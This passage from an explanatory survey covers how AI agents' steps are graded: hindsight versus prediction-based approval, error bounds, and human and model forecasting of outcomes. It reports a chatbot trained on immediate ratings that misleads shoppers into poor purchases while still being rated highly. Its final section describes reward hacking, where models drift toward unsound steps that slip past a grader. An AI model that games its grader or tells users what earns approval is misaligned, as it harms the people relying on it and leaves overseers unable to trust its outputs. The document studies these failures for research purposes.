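A positive $\Delta$ means the model is more likely to write the same step when it is given the result. Weighting this signal equally at every step raised success on WebShop from 56.4% to 62.8% but slightly lowered it on ALFWorld. Giving more weight to the steps with the largest $\Delta$ raised success on WebShop to 75.2% and improved ALFWorld from 62.9% to 68.6% in familiar rooms and from 58.2% to 68.7% in new ones. Assigning those weights to the wrong steps removed nearly all the benefit on WebShop but kept a good part of it on ALFWorld, so choosing the right steps doesn't fully explain the gain on ALFWorld. The results come from single training runs, and Zheng and colleagues point out that $\Delta$ doesn't measure how much a step caused the final result.

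### Asking people to label an agent's steps

JEV's scores need something to be compared with, and people are the natural choice. But people also find it hard to label an agent's steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, which included answering questions by searching, calling software tools and handling customer requests under a company's policy. Experts labelled all 8,509 of the agents' steps:

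- **+1** for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

Under an *error-propagation rule*, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads a customer's booking as refundable and then calculates the refund, the calculation gets −1 even if the arithmetic is right. *Hard2Verify* has a similar rule for proofs.

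The rule affects how useful the labels are for choosing between runs. Fan and colleagues had models grade eight runs of each research task and pick one. Dropping the rule cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning version from 64.2% to 50.9%, while the version without extended reasoning improved from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the drop seven tasks and the improvement two.

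Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Because most steps fall into the same few categories, two people would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The team reports a kappa of 0.767, which implies that the experts would agree about 53% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was therefore roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

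In pilot studies, annotators found many steps ambiguous, especially in the harder search tasks and in customer service. The team then gave them official solutions and labels from three language models, with instructions to check each step for themselves. A separate group later relabelled 100 runs without the models' labels and agreed with the final labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and didn't bias it much, which seems plausible, since the models matched the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. Still, annotators could see from an official solution which searches were worth making, and the agent didn't have one. Agreement of 89.1% is therefore evidence that people can label these steps consistently with such help, but not of how well they could do so from the prefix alone.

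The written rules also mix the two views. Under their prompt, model graders must avoid hindsight bias and use only the information available at each step, but they are given the complete run. A false statement can then get a label of 0 if no later step relies on it, but gets −1 if later steps do. Two identical statements after identical prefixes can therefore get different labels. The single label has to cover both whether the statement is false, which is fixed when the agent makes it, and the harm it does, which depends on the later steps.

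Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, and the models had the most trouble with the 0 label, which marks exploratory steps. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. Even strong graders often marked exploratory steps as correct, and they also confused such steps with errors. Fan and colleagues attribute this to steps whose usefulness becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use a document it retrieved. A fruitless search may have been a sensible attempt or a waste of time, and the record of that step often looks the same in both cases.

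A run's final result is also a poor guide to whether its individual steps were correct. In the customer-service tasks, human labelers marked 47.3% of the steps in failed runs as correct and 8.0% of the steps in successful runs as wrong.

### Customers before and after the purchase

In conversation, the person who gives the grade often also lives with the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping chatbot whose customers each have one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the table of product features. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

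The team compared two ways of collecting ratings for training. With *immediate feedback*, the rating comes at the end of the conversation. With *hindsight simulation*, it comes after a language model has simulated what happens following the purchase, for example that the television turns out not to be 8K. A language model also played the customer. Each training set contained 10,000 comparisons between conversations.

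The difference fits into two short expressions. Let $w$ be the true state of the world, including what the television can do, and let $U(w)$ be how well the customer's decision turns out. The two ratings estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}[U(w)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{w \sim m}[U(w)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation and $m$ is the simulator's model of the world. The chatbot can change $b$ by what it tells the customer, but it can't change $m$, provided the team keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

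Liang and colleagues measured the actual benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one version of the experiment, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average benefit of −0.71. A chatbot trained with hindsight simulation had a rating of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18. When the small chatbot model also simulated the outcomes, less accurately, the benefit was still 0.12.

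Two hundred recruited participants each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
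| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The customers couldn't tell the two chatbots apart from the conversation alone, but their ratings of the two differed by more than a point once they learned one more fact. The television's resolution didn't depend on anything that happened after the conversation, and it was already in the chatbot's table. A grader with the same table could have marked the claim of 8K resolution as false as soon as the chatbot made it. For these customers, hindsight mostly meant access to evidence that already existed, so the fall in ratings doesn't show that the quality of the chatbot's statements depended on what followed.

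What the customer learns after a purchase can also be incomplete. The team reports one failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that model, and it met the requirement. The purchase didn't reveal that the cheaper model also had adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to lower the rating. The actual benefit was 770/950, or about 0.81.

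### When a question pays off one turn later

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because such a question gives the user nothing when the model asks it. Annotators who compare a complete answer with a clarifying question, without seeing what follows, may prefer the answer even if it assumes the wrong meaning. For example, a user who asks about football could mean either of two sports.

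One proposed method is to grade a model's response after the next exchange. For each ambiguous question, the method takes the different answers that human annotators gave in an existing dataset and creates one simulated user for each answer. Each simulated user replies to the model's clarifying question according to the answer it wants, and the model then gives a final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, so that the model doesn't ask unnecessary questions.

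Suppose four users send the same request but each means something different by it. A direct answer can satisfy one of them, scoring 0.25. A clarifying question that separates all four meanings can score 1. A vague question that still leaves three users with the wrong answer also scores 0.25, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

The team trained three base models to ask questions, using different ways of ranking the candidates. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a system finds the answers users wanted and gives few wrong ones.

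| How the team ranked clarifying questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, imitation of examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model that sees only the question | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Share of simulated users who got their answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later results added 4.4 to 5.6 points over the reward model, but not all of this gain comes from seeing one turn further. The ranking also used the correct answers, whereas the general-purpose reward model was trained on ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies and had no answers to check against. Another method also used the users' replies, but ranked each question by how probable the right answers had become. It scored higher than the reward model on Llama 3 (35.9) and Gemma (31.5), but slightly lower on Llama 2 (27.2). On all three models it did worse than counting the users who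 got their answer, so the gain depends partly on how the continuation is scored.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A separate predictor matched human judgements of whether a question was ambiguous 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for their model, but their model gave slightly better answers. Although a question's wording is often enough to show whether it has two meanings, the value of asking for clarification depends on what the model can do with the reply. Their model learned to skip some clarifying questions when it couldn't have used the replies.

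The simulated users always replied patiently and truthfully, and the conversation stopped after one clarifying question. A real user might find the question annoying and leave, so the study measures the benefits of asking more accurately than the drawbacks.

### How luck gets into a hindsight grade

A continuation can show how the agent used a step, or reveal a fact the grader lacked. It also contains events that nobody could have foreseen, and the grader may credit or blame the step for them.

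JEV's score for going to the coffee machine is a likely example. It rose from 0.49 to 0.72 when JEV was given the immediate result. The agent's next action shows that the mug was at the coffee machine, which probably explains the rise. But looking there was reasonable, and would have been equally reasonable if the mug had been in the sink. When JEV was given the whole run, the score fell to 0.44.

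The usual remedy is to average over several continuations, as the clarifying-question study does with its simulated users. With only one user per question, a direct answer to the football question would have scored 1 whenever that user meant the sport the answer assumed. Averaged over all the users, the answer scores only the share of them who meant that sport.

Averaging a judge's credit over many runs doesn't help if the judge is asked only whether a step contributed, because that yes-or-no question ignores how bad the rare failures are. In the airline example, the new flight has a 90% chance of a free seat. An agent that searches first finds a seat in nine runs out of ten, and a judge could reasonably say that the search changed nothing in those runs. If the judge gives the search full credit only when it prevents a disaster, its average credit is 0.1. Cancelling straight away would average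 0.9, since it leads to the new flight nine times out of ten. A thousand runs would give the same averages, even though searching first has the higher expected score, 0.95 against 0.8.

Backups and eligibility checks have the same problem, and the warning about pointless detours in Liu and colleagues' Progress question could make it worse. Their ALFWorld results can't show how serious the problem is, because an agent there can always undo a mistake such as putting a cold mug in a cabinet.

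Hiding the final result from the judge helps only a little. Liu and colleagues removed the success labels and, in WebShop, the page with the final score, but a judge that can read the whole run can often work out how it ended. The judge also needs to consider whether the agent could have known what the later steps reveal. The shopping chatbot could see the television's specifications when it claimed 8K resolution, so it was fair for the customer to lower the rating afterwards. Suppose instead that the table didn't list the resolution, the chatbot told the customer it wasn't listed, and the customer bought the television anyway and was disappointed. The second rating might fall just as far, even though the advice was accurate and a grader who checked the conversation against the table would have approved it.

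## When a prediction of consequences is good enough for approval

A hindsight grade comes too late to stop an airline agent from cancelling a booking. A grader who must approve the cancellation in advance can only predict its consequences, and some of her predictions will be wrong. Two results from reinforcement learning theory bound how much those errors can worsen the outcome of a whole task. One bound depends on how often she picks a worse step and how much each mistake worsens the outcome, and the other depends on how far off her predictions are.

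### Mistakes that someone could put right

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to imitate an expert, such as one that steers a car in a racing game. Their result also covers an agent that always takes the step its grader ranks first, if "the expert" means an agent that always takes the best available step. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, and the grader's choice differs from the expert's at an average rate of $e$ per step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong choice can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compared with letting the expert do everything, the expected loss over the whole task is at most

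$$u \cdot T \cdot e.$$

With 50 steps and an error rate of 2%, the agent makes one wrong choice per task on average. If a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the task's total loss, the expected added loss is at most 1 × 50 × 0.02 = 1. If it can add up to 10, the limit rises to 10. In this setup the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total for a task is between 0 and 50, and an added loss of 10 is a fifth of that range.

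The number $u$ measures recoverability. In the booking example, approving the early cancellation loses 1.5 points if there is no seat. The average loss is therefore 0.15 points when the chance of a seat is 90%, and 0.9 points on a holiday weekend, when the chance is 40%. If the airline reinstates cancelled bookings for free, the mistake loses no points, and the grader can approve the early cancellation every time.

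The proof uses a series of hypothetical handovers. First the expert does the whole task. Then the agent takes step 1 and the expert does the rest, then the agent takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the agent does everything. Each version differs from the previous one only in who takes one step, and that step starts from wherever the agent's earlier steps have led. If the agent and the expert would choose the same step there, nothing changes. Otherwise, the change makes the result worse by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives the limit. The handovers happen only in the proof, so no expert has to be available in practice.

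The error rate has to be measured on the prefixes that the agent itself reaches. If we measure it on the expert's work instead, Ross and colleagues show that the limit becomes $T^2 e$. For the same 50 steps and 2%, that is 50, the whole range. They note that some problems are that bad. One early mistake can take the agent somewhere the expert never goes, where nobody has tested the grader. A grader who does well on tidy transcripts from a competent agent may do much worse on the agent she has to supervise. To deal with this, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done at each point the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data.

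### Small errors at every step

The other result suits a grader who gives each available step a number. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected final result if the agent takes step $a$ after prefix $s$ and then continues as well as possible, and $V^*(s)$ for the value of the best step. Suppose the grader's prediction $\hat{Q}$ is never off by more than $d$, and the agent takes the step $\hat{a}$ that she rates highest. If the best step is $a^*$, then

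$$Q^*(s,a^*) \le \hat{Q}(s,a^*) + d \le \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) + d \le Q^*(s,\hat{a}) + 2d.$$

The middle inequality holds because she rated $\hat{a}$ at least as highly as $a^*$. So each choice is at most $2d$ worse than the best step, because she may have underrated the best step by as much as $d$ and overrated the one she chose by as much as $d$.

To get from one step to a whole task we need the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. In the form that matters here, it states that

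$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent that follows the grader, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the prefixes it reaches and the steps it takes. The handovers prove this too, because each term is what the agent loses by taking one step itself before the expert takes over. No term is larger than $2d$, so the total loss is at most $2dT$.

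This is a weak guarantee. If the grader predicts every chance of success to within one percentage point, $d$ is 0.01, and over 50 steps the limit is 2 × 0.01 × 50 = 1. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so the limit rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most five percentage points, she would have to predict every chance to within 0.05 percentage points ($d$ = 0.0005).

The worst case is possible, at least in theory. Suppose a program is certain to work at the start, and a coding agent has 50 edits to make. Each edit has a careful version, which leaves the chance of success unchanged, and a hasty version, which lowers it by two percentage points. The grader underrates every careful version by one point and overrates every hasty version by one point, so she rates them equally. If she always approves the hasty version, the program is certain to fail after all 50 edits.

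Real errors are seldom so perfectly arranged. A grader who is too optimistic by 20 points about everything still ranks the steps correctly, since the error is the same for all of them. If the best step is ahead of the others by more than $2d$, she can't rank it wrongly at all. The two limits also combine. A wrong choice costs at most $2d$ and a right one costs nothing, so a grader who is wrong on a share $e$ of the agent's steps loses at most

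$$2d \cdot T \cdot e.$$

With $d$ = 0.01, 50 steps and an error rate of 2%, that is two percentage points, whereas the earlier calculation guaranteed nothing. For a long task, then, knowing how often a grader puts a worse step first is much more useful than knowing only that her predictions are close.

### The short-sighted grader

Many graders look only a few steps ahead rather than trying to predict the final result. Suppose a grader compares two steps by the value each adds within the next $h$ steps. Let $D$ be the difference in value within those $h$ steps and $U$ the difference after them. The true difference is $D + U$, but she ranks by $D$ alone, so she gets the ranking wrong exactly when $U$ has the opposite sign from $D$ and is larger in magnitude.

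Suppose a coding agent finds a bug in how a program handles dates. A quick patch takes one hour, and a proper fix, which never fails, takes four. The patch fails next month, which takes two hours to deal with, and again at the end of the year, which takes three.

| How far the grader looks | Hours for the patch | Hours for the proper fix | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the repair is finished | 1 | 4 | Patch |
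| Two months | 3 | 4 | Patch |
| Two years | 6 | 4 | Proper fix |

At first she counts the three hours the patch saves but misses the five hours lost to two later failures. If those failures had taken only two hours in total, she would have been right to favour the patch, even without knowing about them.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In chess, a player who looks one move ahead may like a queen move because it gives check. Looking a little further, she sees that her opponent can take the queen, so she rejects the move. If she looks further still, she may see that taking the queen lets her give checkmate, so her first choice was right.

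Ranking two choices by their first $h$ steps is safe if their later results can't differ much in value. Suppose that, after $h$ steps, the agent can switch from the result of either choice to the result of the other and lose at most $c$ in value by switching. Then the two positions differ in value by at most $c$, so a lead of more than $c$ over the first $h$ steps gives the right ranking. If the agent can replace the patch with the proper fix at any time with four hours of work, a three-hour lead isn't enough. It would be enough if the replacement took one hour and the failures did no damage in the meantime.

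The other remedy is to look $h$ steps ahead and then estimate the value of the position at the end. AlphaGo did this when it chose Move 37, using a network that predicted the winner. The grader's remaining error is the error in that estimate, and the limit of $2dT$ applies again.

### Foresight in human feedback

People who grade an agent's behaviour often consider what is likely to happen next as well as what they see. Developers commonly train models on human choices between two short clips of behaviour, and the usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage shown, so a grader who counted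 only visible reward would prefer the car that is about to crash.

Their alternative is that people compare *regret*, which adds up how far each step fell short of the best one:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

These are the same terms as in the performance difference lemma, so a person who prefers the clip with less regret prefers the one whose actions did less damage to the eventual result. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world game and found that regret predicted them better than visible reward did. Agents trained on the assumption that people judge by regret also performed better. Every action in the game had a fixed result, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would still judge by regret when luck is involved, which is where Baron and Hershey found outcome bias. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise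 the best step when they see it, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise.

In an earlier experiment, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every move, the trainer set a slider between −50 for punishment and 50 for praise. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

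Trainers graded the same first move of that third round differently depending on how their dog had behaved before. The average grade was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been passable, and −10.8 when it had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback roughly follows the advantage, which compares a step with what the learner usually does.

The averages only partly fit this. A dog that had always taken the roundabout route was doing what it usually did, so its move had an advantage of 0, but trainers punished it. They seem to have compared the move with the best route as well as with the dog's past behaviour. The trainers could also predict consequences easily, because they had watched examples of all three kinds of behaviour before they started. If a positive grade can mean "better than last time", it isn't evidence that the step was good, so a developer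 who wants that evidence has to ask trainers to grade whether the step was good.

In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* tested how far ahead an agent should look when it learns from such grades. They varied the discount factor, which sets how much future grades count. At 0 the agent considers only its next grade, and at 1 it gives all future grades equal weight. In one task, a simulated car has to drive back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone built 19 models of human grades from 19 people's training sessions. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and the agents they inspected were going round in circles.

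In a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze with one of five discount factors. The agents that chose moves based only on the next grade did best, and success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The shortest route was 19 moves long. Such an agent can follow a route that long only if the grades favor moves in the right direction, so the trainers must have been judging moves by where they led.

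Knox and Stone instead attribute their result to people giving more praise than punishment. An agent that adds up future grades can then earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal, which ends the round. In 35 of the 42 trained models, at least one such loop had a positive total. *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards*, a later account of this line of work, supports this explanation. It reports that agents could learn far-sightedly from human grades once the task no longer ended at the goal. The experiment therefore shows that people's grades can reflect enough foresight to guide an agent through a small maze, but not that adding up future grades always does harm. MONA, a training method covered in the next section, relies on the grader for this kind of foresight.

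### When experience produces good forecasts

People can easily see where a path through a small maze leads, but consequences are harder to predict in some other settings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of experienced firefighters, set out to find where they disagreed. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those regularities.

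An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and they play thousands of hands, so they can develop skilled intuition. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein doubted intuitive forecasts of individual share prices or of political events years ahead. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, since people can feel just as sure in an environment with nothing to learn.

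An airline employee who has handled thousands of rebookings is well placed to predict how often a flight fills up, because she sees the result within minutes and the pattern repeats every week. She may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a customer will still be glad of the change a year later, because she never finds out.

Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer (2015) add that feedback can be plentiful and still mislead. They call a learning environment *kind* when the experience people learn from matches the situations in which they will use it, and *wicked* when it doesn't. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician known for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, spreading the disease from one to the next with his hands. His predictions kept coming true, so experience only made him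 more confident.

Approval can itself create a wicked environment, because a grader who rejects a step usually never learns how it would have turned out. If she wrongly believes that a certain kind of step is bad, she rejects it every time and never sees an outcome that would show her mistake. A developer could correct this by letting through a random sample of the steps she would have rejected, but only where a mistake is easy to undo.

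*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Lightning Rod Labs, provides direct evidence that feedback on outcomes improves language models' forecasts. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about events after a cut-off date, giving it only news published before that date. The events had since happened, so a second model could look up the results, and the first was rewarded according to the probability it had given to what occurred.

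The team then tested the model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.179 afterwards. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but no such training scored 0.211. Turtel and colleagues also report that the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The questions resolved within days or weeks, and the model's predictions didn't affect the answers. Forecasts about its own steps would be harder to learn from, because rejected steps leave no record of what would have followed.

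### Predicting which research ideas will work

Research results are hard to forecast because experiments take months, few researchers complete more than a handful of comparable projects, and nobody tests the ideas that reviewers reject. But recent studies have tested how well people and models predict research results, and their designs are good enough to give rough error rates.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the rest by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored the ideas as written proposals. The team randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing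 where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

| | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers preferred the AI ideas on every measure before anyone carried the ideas out, but not afterwards. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, though with only 43 projects that lead could be chance. Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

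For the 19 human ideas, the average effectiveness score hardly changed, but the correlation between the scores before and after was only 0.02. Reviewers were about right on average but had almost no idea which proposals would do better than others. For AI ideas the correlation was 0.17, and for excitement it was −0.32. The samples are small enough that a true correlation of 0.4 could still have produced both effectiveness correlations, and the later scores also depend on how well each researcher carried out the idea. Even so, someone choosing between two ideas needs to rank them, and the earlier scores gave little help with that.

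The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. Several had scored proposals on the assumption that the experiments would succeed, and one wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict". Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and would deserve a 7 if it worked and a 3 if it didn't. Its expected score is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2. A reviewer who assumes success gives it a 7, the same score as an idea that is certain to earn a 7. Asking reviewers to rate the chance of success separately would show the difference.

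A careful grader with a checklist could have caught some of the problems by inspecting the proposals, so not all of the gap was a failure of foresight. One AI idea relied on test material that didn't exist. Six others included studies with human raters, which the researchers later replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, although leaving those six out didn't change the result. Reviewers also almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements until they saw the experiments.

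Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked the more precise question of which of two methods with the same goal scores better on a set of benchmarks, given descriptions of both. They took the pairs and results from published papers and required at least three benchmarks per pair. Twenty-five researchers, five per topic, predicted the results for 45 pairs in language research, spending nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of each group of five was right for 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance. The most accurate expert in each topic, chosen after the fact, was right for 60.0% of the pairs overall.

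The team's own system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers, was right on 64.4% of the pairs. It got 29 right and the experts got 22, which is too small a difference to establish that the system is better. The full set of 1,585 pairs gives stronger evidence that the system can predict results at all. It was right on 77% of them, compared with about 52% for the same model before training.

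Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random, which may be slightly unfair. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the two descriptions, and counted an answer as right only if the model picked the winning method both times. A model guessing at random each time would do that for only a quarter of the pairs. The improvement from training is large either way. It fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since the system had thousands of comparable cases with clear results, far more than any human reviewer gets.

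Authors tend to publish methods that beat the alternatives, so the system might simply have learned to prefer the newer method. The team checked for this and found that its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method won. It was less accurate when the losing idea was the more complex or specialised of the two. The team also tested it on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and a baseline, using experiments that researchers had run for about 100 hours each. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

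Deciding what to work on is a broader task than choosing between two finished proposals. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 tasks in four areas of AI research. A model might have to forecast which direction will gain momentum, identify the main obstacle in a field, rank research plans or choose a venue for a paper. It could consult only papers published before a cut-off date in late 2025, and the team compared its answers with what researchers published in the following months.

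They tested each of four models on its own, with a search tool, and inside three kinds of research agent. The scores below are averages over the four models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| | Agrees with later research | Evidence supports the decision | Persuasive to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.617 | – | 0.596 |
| Model with search | 0.622 | 0.540 | 0.628 |
| Research agents | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.646 |

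The agents' answers had better evidence and scored higher for persuasiveness, but they agreed with later research only slightly more often. The three scales measure different things, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The persuasiveness scores come from a program trained to imitate human ratings, which it did reasonably well.

A persuasive case can still lead to a poor forecast. One agent, asked to rank research plans, put the evaluation of robots and other embodied systems last because the tools for it were immature. Its evidence was good, scoring 0.892 for support, and a grader who checked each citation would have found nothing wrong. But the reference answer drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact and treated the lack of good evaluation as the most urgent problem, so the agent scored only 0.200 for agreement with later research.

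Tian and colleagues call this evidence-to-decision drift, and report that answers with more drift agreed less with later research (a correlation of −0.61 in one sample). Part of that correlation results from how they measured drift, which was by comparing each answer with the reference decision. Their intervention is better evidence. When the agents had to check their reasoning before committing, for example by separating causes from symptoms, agreement rose by 0.028, about as much as the agents had gained over a model working alone. Agreement with later research is an imperfect measure of good judgement, since a field can spend six months on something that wasn't worth doing.

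Taken at face value, the experts' 48.9% accuracy means that a group choosing between two ideas like these is wrong about half the time. Suppose a laboratory makes ten such choices and loses 100 hours whenever it picks the worse idea. With $e$ = 0.5, the first limit on its expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × 100 = 500 hours. The trained system's 64.4% accuracy would lower this to 356 hours. If a pilot experiment instead revealed a poor choice after ten hours, and the laboratory then switched to the better idea, the limit would fall to 50 hours without any improvement in forecasting.

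## What training on step approval does to each kind of step

The theoretical limits on a grader's mistakes use her error rate on the steps the agent takes. If a developer trains the agent on her approval, that rate goes out of date, because every update moves the agent towards steps she approves, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a grader approves 95% of the sound steps in a model's proofs. She rejects every unsound step except one kind, which always gets past her: a line that skips an awkward case with the words "by symmetry". At first 80% of the model's steps are sound and 0.4% are of this kind, so 0.76/(0.76 + 0.004), or 99.5%, of the steps she approves are sound. A developer now keeps only the approved steps, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. Each round removes 5% of the sound steps and none of the "by symmetry" ones, so after $n$ rounds the ratio of sound steps to the others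 is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95^n}{0.004} = 200 \times 0.95^n.$$

After 104 rounds, most of the model's steps are unsound. On a hard problem, where the model might start with 5% sound steps and 2% of the other kind, this takes only 18 rounds. The grader is no worse than before, but her figure of 99.5% applied to a mixture of steps that the model no longer writes.

This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Its form depends on whether the grader judges a step's validity or its expected consequences.

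### Steps graded on validity

PRMs are an obvious target because they score every step and make mistakes. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with diagrams. It compared rewarding final answers alone with two versions that also used a PRM. One added the solution's average PRM score to its reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both PRM versions got fewer of the 500 test problems right than training on final answers alone, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps.

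The team traces this to the PRM's training labels. Once a solution contains an error, later steps seldom lead to the right answer, so the labels mark late steps as wrong more often than early ones, and the PRM learned to score late steps low. Suppose it scores five careful steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.74, and scores both steps of a solution that jumps to an answer 0.9. If the reward is the average step score plus 1 for a right answer, the two-step solution gets a higher reward on average unless the careful one is more likely to be right by over 16 percentage points. A model trained on this reward learns to write short solutions and avoid steps that the PRM might score low.

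The same PRM remained good at picking the best of several solutions and at spotting wrong ones throughout training. Its comparisons were still informative, even though its raw scores made a bad target. The team therefore changed the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, no sharp drop in PRM score} \\ 1-\gamma & \text{right answer, but a sharp drop} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer,} \end{cases}$$

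where a sharp drop means that the score falls by more than a set fraction from one step to the next, and $\gamma$ is the penalty. A wrong answer now earns nothing however good its steps look, and a gradual decline in scores costs nothing. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.2, though this compares it with the model before reinforcement learning, so some of the gain would probably have come from final answers alone.

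A PRM can also reward fluent solutions that are wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that the largest value occurs when all four numbers are equal, and answered 3/4. Setting $w = z = 3$ and $x = y = 5$ gives 55/68, or about 0.81, so the assumption is false, and a careful grader could reject it on inspection. But the solution was well organised and its inequalities were plausible, and the PRM scored it 0.736.

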